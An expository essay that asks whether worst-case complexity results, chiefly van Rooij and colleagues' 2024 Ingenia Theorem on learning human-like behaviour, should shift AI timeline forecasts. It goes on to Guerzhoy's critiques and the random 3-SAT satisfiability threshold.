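# When worst-case intractability results should and should not move AI timeline forecasts

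## What an intractability proof says and what a timeline forecast says

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. Its best-known results are intractability proofs, which show that, under some widely believed assumption, no program can solve a certain problem quickly on every input. Some of these problems look a lot like thinking. They include planning a route, reasoning from uncertain evidence, finding a mathematical proof and learning a rule from data.

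Some people have treated intractability theorems as evidence about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, presented a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, concluded in a press release carried by ScienceBlog that creating a machine with human-level cognition is "impossible" and that chasing the goal is "a fool's errand". Many forecasters expect such machines within a few decades. Either one side is mistaken or the proof concerns something other than what the forecasters have in mind.

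### Problems, instances and growth

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with its inputs left unspecified, and an instance is the same question with specific inputs. For example, the travelling salesman problem is the question of whether there is a tour of a given set of cities shorter than a given length. A particular map and length make an instance. Complexity theorems are about problems, not the particular instance that someone planning a delivery route has to solve.

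Theorists measure the size of an instance by a number n (here, the number of cities) and ask how the number of computing steps grows with n. By the usual convention, which Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, sets out, a method is efficient if some polynomial such as n² or n³ bounds its running time from above, and inefficient if its running time grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

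| n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 8 microseconds | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 60 | 216,000 | 0.2 milliseconds | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 million | 1 millisecond | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Better hardware barely helps the exponential method. A machine a thousand times faster lets the cubic method handle inputs ten times as large, but it only takes the exponential method from n = 60 to n = 70.

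The convention is crude, as Aaronson concedes. A method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far quicker in practice than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and some growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential. Theorists keep the convention because polynomial-time methods have so often been the usable ones.

### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find them. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, is in NP because checking a completed grid only requires going through its rows, columns and boxes. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, and nobody has settled it.

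Almost all complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that his confidence that P ≠ NP had fallen from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, and then risen to 96% when AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

Because the question of whether P = NP is still open, theorists prove hardness by comparing problems. A reduction is a proof that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. Typically, the proof shows how to quickly convert any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast method for B would then also solve A quickly, so if A has no fast method, B has none either. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way. A polynomial-time method for any one NP-hard problem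 would therefore prove that P = NP.

The instances of B that encode instances of A are often peculiar, with a structure that exists only to carry the encoding. The reduction shows that no fast method solves all of these instances. It doesn't show whether a fast method could solve the rest, including those that come up in a warehouse or a laboratory.

Methods may also use random coin tosses. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised method can solve in polynomial time. According to *Complexity Science for Simpletons*, the method must answer every instance correctly with a probability of at least two-thirds over its coin tosses. Running the method 400 times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to below one in a billion. Most theorists conjecture that P = BPP, in which case coin tosses never make an intractable problem tractable. Many hardness results nonetheless assume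 NP ⊄ BPP, meaning that no randomised method can solve at least one problem in NP in polynomial time.

### Worst case and average case

A problem is hard in the worst case if for every efficient method there is some input on which it fails, either by answering wrongly or by running too long. It is hard in the average case if every efficient method fails on most inputs from a stated distribution. In symbols, with A ranging over efficient methods, x over inputs and D standing for the distribution:

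- worst case: for all A there exists an x such that A fails on x;
- average case: for all A, the probability that A fails on an x drawn from D is high.

NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case. The input that causes trouble may differ from method to method. No single instance is hard for every method, because a program with the answer to that instance written into it could print it immediately. So it makes no sense to call a particular map or dataset NP-hard.

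Ordinary programming offers a mild illustration of how far the worst case can lie from the usual one. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an online essay, compares two ways of sorting a list. Merge sort never needs more than about n log n steps, while Quicksort can need n² on an unlucky list, and yet Quicksort is usually the faster. (That is a fact about two methods. A hardness theorem covers all methods at once, which is why it is so much harder to prove.)

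An average-case claim must specify a distribution of inputs, because a problem may be hard under one distribution and easy under another. Theorists generally require the distribution to be samplable, meaning that an efficient program can draw instances from it. Otherwise, the hard instances might be ones that nobody could produce. Average-case hardness implies worst-case hardness, because a method that fails on most inputs fails on at least one. Nobody knows whether worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness for NP. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) called this a major open question in *Average-Case Complexity*, and it was still open in October 2026, when Goldberg, Hu and colleagues returned to it in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*. A proof that a problem is NP-hard therefore does not currently justify concluding that its typical instances are hard.

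### Learning from examples

Learning needs its own definition, because a learner must do well on cases it has not seen. Leslie Valiant introduced the standard model in 1984. Aaronson illustrates it with a bank that has past borrowers' credit histories and records of who defaulted. The bank wants a rule that predicts default for new applicants. The model assumes that past and future borrowers come independently from the same distribution D, and that the true rule belongs to a known class H of candidates.

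Suppose the bank will tolerate an error rate ε on new applicants, and a probability δ that the whole exercise misleads it. Then

m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

examples are enough, in the sense that any rule in H that fits all m of them will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new cases. The proof is short. A rule with an error rate above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, and the formula picks m large enough to push this under δ. Because m depends only on the logarithm of |H|, the numbers stay modest: with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate rules, an error rate of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, about 70,000 examples will do.

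The theorem does not provide a way to find a rule that fits. Trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates one by one is infeasible, and for some classes H there may be no efficient way to search. A learner can therefore fail because it has too little data or too little computing time, and intractability theorems about learning concern computing time.

A hardness theorem about learning can sound like an average-case result because the examples are drawn at random. But it often has the form "for every efficient learner there is a distribution on which it fails", which is a worst-case claim over distributions instead of inputs.

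### What a forecast contains

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date by which AI reaches a stated capability, but people tend to remember a single year. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year when a distribution has a long right tail.

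In a timeline forecast, the capability matters as much as the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

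The experts also forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and their median was 2030. The same people gave dates twenty years apart in the same month because they were forecasting different things. The narrower forecast is also easier to check. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was tasks of 3.4 hours, and before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

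### From theorem to forecast

The inference that connects the two has a simple form:

1. A theorem establishes that task T is intractable.
2. Human-level AI needs T.
3. So human-level AI is far off.

An argument for delay has to be about resources in this way, because a program that converses like a person is possible in principle. Aaronson imagines a table that lists every possible conversation up to some enormous length, with a suitable human reply beside each. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program that consults it exists in principle. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) separates claims that human-level language is uncomputable from claims that it is computable but intractable, and from claims that a machine could produce it efficiently but could not learn to from a feasible amount of data. T may be something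 the finished system has to do, such as planning, or something its builders have to do, such as training it. The mathematician Gil Kalai pointed out to Aaronson that an efficient program with human abilities might exist and still be exponentially hard to find.

The inference from an intractability proof to a timeline forecast can fail at several steps. Aaronson discusses some of these weak points as long-standing complaints against complexity theory, but warns that they don't justify dismissing a result just because one dislikes it. A critic should say which step fails, so that others have a specific claim they could refute.

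A problem that is intractable in the worst case may still be tractable on the inputs that matter. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that people have solved instances with as many as 85,900 cities. The hardness result is relevant to a forecast if the instances an AI system meets resemble the unusual ones that reductions produce, but not if they resemble the ones people have solved.

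Proofs and forecasts can also differ in what counts as success. A theorem about the difficulty of finding the best answer doesn't rule out finding a very good one, and human-level AI is measured against humans, who seldom find the best answer either. For example, the same essay cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. For some problems, though, theorists have proved that finding even a decent approximation is NP-hard, so it matters whether a particular theorem applies to approximate answers or only to exact ones.

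Nearly every theorem of this kind also depends on an unproved assumption, and some assumptions are stronger than others. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarizes the Exponential Time Hypothesis as the claim that Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, takes exponential time in the worst case. The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, so lower bounds that depended on it are no longer supported, though results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected.

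That refutation also shows why input size matters. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the new algorithm's parameters that it is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store. A believed statement about growth as n goes to infinity turned out to be false, but no formula that anyone could actually store became easier to solve. Hardness theorems also leave open what happens at practical sizes. An exponential running time may make a problem infeasible at n = 60 or only at sizes that nobody meets, and the theorem alone does not settle which, or give a date. To get from a growth rate to a year, a forecaster needs some idea of how large n is for human-level AI and how much computing power people will have by when.

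Finally, human-level AI may not need T. Aaronson observes that the problems theorists call intractable are generally ones that experience suggests are at least as hard for people as for computers. If people cannot do T in general, a machine can match them without doing it. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, draws a related distinction between the formal P versus NP conjecture and the practical benefits people once hoped P = NP would bring, most of which AI and other advances in computing are delivering anyway.

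If people can do T, a different difficulty arises, because some physical process produced people. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who accepts P ≠ NP and thinks no physical process could tractably produce human-level language must believe that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument counts against claims that every possible route to human-level ability is intractable. It counts much less against a theorem about one route, such as learning from recorded behaviour alone, because evolution did not take that route. The question to ask about such a theorem is whether AI developers are limited to the route it covers.

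## The 2024 proof about learning human-like behaviour

In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues published a theorem about training a program on records of what people do, which is one route to human-level AI. They accept computationalism, the view that human cognition is a form of computation, so they agree that a program with human abilities is possible in principle. They claim that no method of learning from data can find such a program in a feasible amount of time. They wrote mainly for cognitive scientists, some of whom now treat language models as theories of the mind or as substitutes for the people in psychology experiments, and they offered the theorem partly as a reason to stop doing so.

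### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof starts from a thought experiment about an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour from a distribution D as time allows. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might display in it. Ingenia has to produce a program A that behaves approximately like the people in D when given new situations.

Ingenia's data contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias, whereas real developers train largely on text scraped from the internet. Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. A suitable program certainly exists, because some computation in human heads generated the data. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that each of these idealisations makes the task easier, and that a proof that Ingenia's task is intractable therefore gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one.

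To make the task precise, they encode situations as strings of n bits and behaviours as strings of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set that people may display in situation s. Picking a behaviour uniformly at random gives a human-like one with probability |Bₛ|/|B|, which is the chance level. Ingenia may write programs in any language that can express at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines, and has room for a program of at most K bits. The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, is as follows. Given K and a way of sampling from D, find a program A of length at most K that, with probability at least δ(n) over the random examples, satisfies

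Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Both δ and ε only have to be non-negligible, meaning at least 1/nᵈ for some constant d once n is large enough. (So 1/n³ is non-negligible and 2⁻ⁿ is not.)

This requirement is very weak. Suppose a remark has 1,000 possible replies and a person might give any of 20 of them. Random choice then succeeds 2% of the time. A program that succeeded 2.1% of the time could pass, and Ingenia might need to find such a program in only one attempt out of a hundred. The formalisation also allows every candidate program to run in polynomial time, so the difficulty is in finding A, not running it.

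### An artificial problem about secrets

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues concede is somewhat unnatural and has no direct real-world counterpart. Here each example (x, y) consists of a string x of n bits and a label y of one bit. The solver can sample from the distribution, knows a size k, and has a guarantee that one of two cases holds:

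- perfect: some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time;
- chance: no program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts y with probability above 1/2 + 2^(−n^c), for a constant c between 0 and 1.

Deciding which case holds is NP-hard, even though the two cases are almost as far apart as they could be. With n = 1,000 and c = 0.9, the margin over one-half in the chance case is about 10⁻¹⁵¹.

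Hirahara (2022) proved this in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, settling a question that Ko had raised three decades earlier. The reduction is randomised, so the conclusion that no efficient randomised method solves the problem depends on assuming that NP ⊄ BPP. The distribution is samplable, meaning that it comes with a circuit that generates examples from it. In the perfect case, the short program computes a linear function over GF(2), which means that it reports whether an odd number of certain bits of x are 1. The problem stays hard even if the chance case also covers programs that are longer by a factor that grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed power of n.

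To build each hard example, Hirahara splits a random secret bit into shares for a number of people, using a standard cryptographic technique called secret sharing. Certain groups can combine their shares to recover the bit, and all other groups learn nothing about it. Each person also has a long random key that masks their share. The input x contains all the masked shares, and the label y is the secret bit.

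A program that contains someone's key can unmask that person's share. To predict y, it must contain the keys of a group that can recover the secret, so its length depends on the size of that group. Suppose each key is 10,000 bits long. If some group of five people can recover the secret, a program of little more than 50,000 bits predicts y perfectly. If every such group has at least fifty members, a program much shorter than 500,000 bits does essentially no better than guessing. Deciding whether a short predictor exists therefore amounts to finding how small a sufficient group can be, and earlier work had shown that even approximating this number is NP-hard.

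### The reduction

Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast learner for Ingenia's task would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. The method runs like this:

1. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K = k. There are two possible behaviours and one of them is right, so the chance level is 1/2.
2. Run the learner on examples from the distribution and collect the program A that it outputs.
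3. Draw fresh examples and count how often A predicts the label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the most accurate program.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program beats 1/2 by a non-negligible margin, and "chance" otherwise.

In the perfect case, a good program of length K exists, so each run of the learner has a probability of at least δ of producing one that beats chance. In the chance case, no program short enough to qualify can do noticeably better than 1/2, so whatever the learner produces will fail the test on fresh examples.

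The numbers of runs and tests needed grow only polynomially with n, because δ and ε never fall below 1/nᵈ. Suppose, for example, that the learner succeeds in only 1% of runs, and then beats chance by only one percentage point. After 700 runs, the probability that every run has failed is below one in a thousand. Each of the 700 programs is then tested on 270,000 fresh examples, with a pass mark of 50.5%. The probability that any program no better than chance passes is also below one in a thousand.

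A polynomial-time learner would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, which would contradict Hirahara's result if NP ⊄ BPP. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

### From the theorem to "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, arguing that these are already open-ended. They also think engineers could not get round the theorem by building a mind in pieces, because a tractable way of building and joining the pieces would be a tractable way of building the whole.

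Developers built existing systems in a feasible amount of time, so on this view those systems cannot have solved the problem. Van Rooij and colleagues call them "decoys" and argue that such systems may look human in casual use but will differ from people when researchers test them rigorously, however much they improve on previous systems.

The paper mainly disputes the claim that AGI is inevitable. It argues that a search is certain to succeed only if there is a tractable procedure that provably finds what it is looking for, and that the theorem rules out such a procedure. That may be a fair reply to a company that promises AGI as a certainty, but it is a weak objection to a forecast. Engineers seldom have a proof in advance that a method will work, and an expert who gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 has not called it inevitable. The proof also provides no basis for the "next few decades",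 since it estimates neither n for a human situation nor future computing power.

Van Rooij and colleagues also write that scaling up would consume an astronomical number of samples and amount of time. The theorem does not support the claim about samples. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) programs of at most K bits. In the perfect case, with K at a billion bits and an error rate of 1%, the formula in the previous section puts the number of examples needed to single out a good program at about 70 billion, but Ingenia lacks the computing time to find that program.

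Guerzhoy uses the Ingenia Theorem as the prime example of a claim about learnability in the taxonomy of sceptical arguments mentioned earlier. Another category covers claims that language models cannot represent what human language requires, such as the "stochastic parrots" comparison with simple models that predict each word from the few before it. A further category covers claims that human language is not a computational process.

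Guerzhoy finds that many arguments are about learnability even when they sound like something else. One is Yann LeCun's view that human-level language needs a model of the world. A large enough neural network could represent such a model, so the doubt is whether it would learn one from text. The categories also show which arguments cannot be used to support each other. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems one would have to model to produce it. Anyone who believes this cannot appeal to the Ingenia Theorem, which assumes that a program matching human behaviour exists.

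### Two meanings of D

Because van Rooij and colleagues wrote their claim down formally, critics could check it line by line. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, located the trouble in the letter D. (The journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had carried the original paper, published the critique in 2026.)

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's task with D as the distribution of human behaviour in human situations. In the reduction, however, the learner receives examples from whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies, such as Hirahara's masked secrets. A learner might do well on human behaviour and fail completely on masked secrets. That learner could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the contradiction the proof depends on would not arise.

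The proof does work if AI-by-Learning requires a learner that succeeds on every samplable distribution, and Guerzhoy points out that the paper's appendix requires success "regardless of the distribution". But AI-by-Learning is then a misleading name for the general problem of learning an efficiently computable rule from examples. Theorists have known since Valiant's work in 1984 that, under standard assumptions, some such rules can't be learned efficiently. The theorem is therefore true when D is arbitrary, but that result isn't about people, and nobody has proved the theorem for the case where D is human behaviour.

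Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the argument with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same because the only property of D it uses is samplability. The argument would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network to do it in 2012. In case someone answers that they were lucky with an intractable problem, Guerzhoy adds a task that is certainly easy: learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. With the same substitution, the argument would show that this task is intractable too.

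The theorem is therefore a worst-case claim over distributions. The headline claim is much stronger, because it requires every efficient learner to fail on the human distribution. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula intractable because satisfiability is NP-hard, when that formula might have only two variables per clause, which would make it easy to solve.

Clean data, free choice of method and a low bar for success make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but having to succeed on every samplable distribution makes it harder. Van Rooij and colleagues give no argument that the task is easier overall, so they haven't shown that its difficulty is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

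### Can the proof be repaired?

Van Rooij and colleagues can point out that D is not wholly arbitrary, since an efficient process must be able to generate it. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and van Rooij's comments online imply that this restriction matters. The restriction is sensible, because people are physical systems that produce their behaviour in a reasonable time, so the human distribution presumably meets it. But so do a great many other distributions, including ones in which speakers mostly utter ungrammatical strings and ones in which the "behaviour" is a cryptographic scrambling of the situation. A hardness result for the whole class does not imply that each distribution in it is hard to learn.

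A proof about people would have to use some property specific to people, which Guerzhoy sees as the first barrier. A mathematical reduction to the problem of learning human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of human behaviour, and none exists. What researchers do know about human behaviour suggests that its distribution is highly structured. For example, photographs have a characteristic statistical structure, and human chess moves have to follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy agrees that it would be very interesting to prove that human behaviour is nonetheless almost arbitrary, but the 2024 paper does not do so.

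A more promising way to repair the proof would be to focus on a subset of human behaviour that is hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues say that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour includes executing ciphers and other algorithms whose outputs nobody can learn to predict, and perhaps a proof could use those.

Guerzhoy has two answers. The first is that people have little working memory, so they write down intermediate steps when they carry out a long algorithm. If the data include those steps, learning may become much easier, and if the data leave them out, the learning problem may no longer be a natural one. For example, no learner can predict what someone will write while encrypting messages with a secret one-time pad (a random key used once), but this is hardly a shortcoming, since other people can't either and they are the standard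 for human-level AI. The second answer is that people may only carry out algorithms close to ones they already know. If the training data contain code for those algorithms, the learner could learn the code instead of inferring each algorithm from its outputs.

The remaining barrier is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The No Free Lunch theorems show that no method is better than another when averaged over all possible problems, but one can be far better on a particular problem. Convolutional networks, whose design suits the structure of natural images, learn from photographs much more easily than a method without that bias would. A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable would have to show that no bias available to engineers suits the task. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has shown this, not that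 a suitable bias exists or that anyone will find it.

The point about bias becomes stronger if the human distribution is a single fixed object. Ingenia has a guarantee that a suitable program A exists, so there also exists a "learner" that ignores its data and simply prints A. This learner succeeds on the human distribution. Nobody knows how to write it, but because it exists, no theorem can show that every efficient learner fails on that one distribution at the sizes A covers. A meaningful theorem would have to concern a large family of possible human distributions, or else limit what the engineer knows at the start. Evolution and culture have already produced human brains and a vast written record, and engineers can draw on both.

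### Testing the low bar on human text

Besides giving the proof, van Rooij and colleagues assert that present systems do not capture human behaviour "even approximately", and so fail the theorem's own standard. A simple calculation can check this claim, because developers train language models to predict what people write.

Suppose the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next word. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words and a person might plausibly write any of 100 of them next, the chance level is 0.2%. A program that always outputs "the" would be right about 5% of the time, because roughly one word in twenty of ordinary English prose is "the". It would be right more often if we also counted places where a person could have written "the" but chose another word. This program beats chance by a factor of at least 25 despite having learned almost nothing. Language models, which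 can continue a text grammatically and relevantly for pages, do far better.

Using longer behaviours does not help the claim. If a behaviour is a whole reply, nearly every string of m bits is gibberish, so the chance level is practically zero. But a person might answer many questions with "I don't know", so a program that always gives this reply also easily beats chance.

The version of AI-by-Learning with the low bar is easy on real human behaviour, because people use some words and replies far more often than others. Hirahara's examples are not uneven in this way. The secret bit is equally often 0 and 1, and in the chance case a short program can find no partial pattern to exploit. A theorem about human-level AI would need a much higher bar, which brings back the problem of defining "human-like".

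As examples of rigorous tests, Van Rooij and colleagues cite Dentella and colleagues, who found language models insensitive to meaning when they tested less frequent aspects of language, and Adolfi and colleagues, who reported both successes and critical failures in neural models of speech recognition. Both studies date from 2023, so the systems they examined are old. More importantly, such results show that a system differs from people in some respects. If the Ingenia Theorem applied to human behaviour, we would expect systems to do no better than chance, so a mixture of successes and failures is evidence that it doesn't apply.

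Van Rooij and colleagues also write that AI systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". This can be true of a very good system. If each situation is encoded in 100 bits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible situations, so a program that is right in 99% of them is still wrong in about 10²⁸.

It is still reasonable to doubt how closely language models resemble people. In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest complained in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* that AI has a history of "conflating artifacts for theories of cognition". A psychologist could accept that complaint and still reject the theorem's application to people, because a system can predict behaviour well without working the way a person does.

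### What remains proved, and the role of program size

The theorem concerns pairs of a samplable distribution D and a size K for which some efficient program of at most K bits predicts perfectly. If NP ⊄ BPP, no randomised polynomial-time learner succeeds on every such pair, where success means outputting, with non-negligible probability, an efficient program of at most K bits that beats chance by a non-negligible margin.

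The hardness result depends on the limit of K bits. Hirahara remarks that in the hard instances it is easy to find some program that fits the data. The label is a linear function of the input bits, so each example gives one linear equation, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds a solution quickly. For inputs of 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such functions, as many as the candidate rules in the bank example, so about 70,000 examples are again enough. The resulting program may be about as long as the input, and deciding whether a much shorter program would also fit the data is NP-hard.

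Dr. Ingenia could therefore learn all of Hirahara's hard distributions in polynomial time, given enough room for the answer. Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as the memory available for storing a program, and note that Ingenia can always buy more. For any fixed distribution, a larger K can only make the task easier, since every program that was short enough before still is. Yet they infer from the option to buy memory that engineers must hope their approach works for larger and larger K. The theorem does apply again at the new size, but to different distributions.

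Real developers are closer to this more generous setting. They care whether a model predicts well and how much it costs to run, and do not need the shortest program that works. Theorists call this improper learning, meaning that the learner may output any efficient predictor. Improper learning can also be hard, but the known proofs start from different assumptions. Hirahara notes that Valiant's 1984 paper derived this hardness from cryptography, and that later work has used other assumptions about average-case hardness.

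A version of the Ingenia Theorem without a tight size limit would be hard to derive from NP-hardness. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that reductions which fix all their queries to the learner in advance cannot do this unless the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapses. Most theorists expect that it does not. For now, such a version would have to assume that certain problems are hard on average, and it would still need an argument connecting those problems to human behaviour.

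## Logical satisfiability: where the hard cases lie

Guerzhoy compared the problem in the 2024 proof to Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-hard but has many easy instances. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied which instances are hard by generating random formulas, timing programs on them and proving theorems about the typical case. Today's programs can solve some industrial formulas with millions of variables but cannot solve some random formulas with fewer than a thousand.

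### Cook's theorem

Hayes (1997), in *Can't Get No Satisfaction*, introduces the problem with a guest list for an embassy ball. The prince wants to invite Peru or exclude Qatar, the queen wants to invite Qatar or Romania or both, and the king wants to snub Romania or Peru or both. If p, q and r stand for inviting Peru, Qatar and Romania, the royal family's demands are

(p ∨ ¬q) ∧ (q ∨ r) ∧ (¬r ∨ ¬p),

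where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and each variable or negated variable inside it is a literal. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. Of the eight possible guest lists, two work: Peru with Qatar, or Romania alone.

In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals, as in

(p ∨ ¬q ∨ s) ∧ (q ∨ r ∨ ¬s) ∧ (¬r ∨ ¬p ∨ s).

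Making q and s true satisfies this formula, whatever the values of p and r. The difficulty of the problem depends heavily on the length of the clauses. When each clause has two literals, as in the embassy puzzle, the problem is called 2-SAT, and an algorithm can solve every instance in time proportional to the length of the formula.

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard, making it the first problem known to be so. The proof starts with any problem in NP and a program that checks its solutions. Cook showed how to write a formula whose variables record the contents of the computer's memory at each step, and whose clauses require the record to begin with the given input, follow the program's rules and end with the program accepting a solution. The formula is satisfiable exactly when a solution exists. Long clauses can then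 be split into clauses of at most three literals by adding variables, so 3-SAT is also NP-complete. For example, (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) becomes (a ∨ b ∨ x) ∧ (¬x ∨ c ∨ d).

### Random formulas and the threshold

To generate a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, one picks three different variables for each clause and negates each with probability one-half. The important quantity is the ratio α = m/n. When α is small, most variables appear in only a few clauses and conflicts are rare. Each variable appears in many clauses when α is large, and satisfying all the clauses is usually impossible.

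A short calculation limits how large α can be before solutions disappear. Take any one assignment of true and false to the variables. A random clause fails under it only if all three literals come out false, which has probability 1/8, so the assignment satisfies all αn clauses with probability (7/8)^(αn). Since there are 2ⁿ assignments, the expected number of solutions is

2ⁿ(7/8)^(αn) = [2(7/8)^α]ⁿ.

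The probability that a formula has any solution is at most the expected number of solutions. If the quantity in square brackets is below 1, the expected number shrinks towards zero as n grows. That quantity equals 1 when α = ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19, so above this ratio almost every large random formula is unsatisfiable.

In experiments, solutions disappear much sooner, at a ratio of about 4.27. The calculation overshoots because it uses the average number of solutions, which a tiny minority of formulas with enormous numbers of solutions keeps high. With 1,000 variables and α = 4.5, the expected number of solutions is about 10⁴⁰, but nearly every such formula has none.

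Mathematicians took decades to close this gap. In 2008, *A new upper bound for 3-SAT*, by Díaz, Kirousis and colleagues, lowered the limit to 4.4898, partly by counting only solutions that stop working if any one false variable becomes true. In October 2026, *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* lowered it to 4.268. A month later, *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* reached 4.26678, the value physicists had predicted using methods from the study of disordered magnets.

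Proving that a fixed threshold exists was also difficult. Friedgut showed in 1999 that the switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is abrupt, but did not show that it settles at one ratio as n grows. In *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, Ding, Sly and Sun (2014) proved that it does when k, the number of literals per clause, is large enough, and derived the exact ratio. Part of their argument, as written, needs k to be at least 3,269. According to *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, Carenini has now proved that a fixed threshold exists for every k of 3 or more.

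### Easy, hard, easy

These theorems locate the threshold but do not cover running time. AI researchers became interested in the threshold because of how search programs behave near it. In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor of NASA's Ames Research Center observed that AI researchers kept proving problems NP-hard although typical instances were easy to solve, and asked where the hard instances were.

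"Where the Really Hard Problems Are" reports backtracking searches on random instances of several NP-complete problems. A backtracking program for satisfiability gives one variable a value, simplifies the formula and continues until it finds a solution or makes some clause false. If a clause becomes false, the program returns to its last choice and tries the other value. For satisfiability and graph colouring, the search took the most work where the probability of a solution dropped to almost zero. The same happened for the problem of finding a closed tour that visits every point of a network exactly once, based on averages over 20 random networks at each setting.

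Hard instances were surprisingly difficult to make on purpose. Before searching, Cheeseman and colleagues simplified their graph-colouring problems with a few rules, such as deleting any point with fewer neighbours than there are colours. They had carefully built some graphs by hand to be hard, but these rules alone reduced every one of them to a trivial case. For satisfiability, they could produce hard formulas only by translating hard colouring problems.

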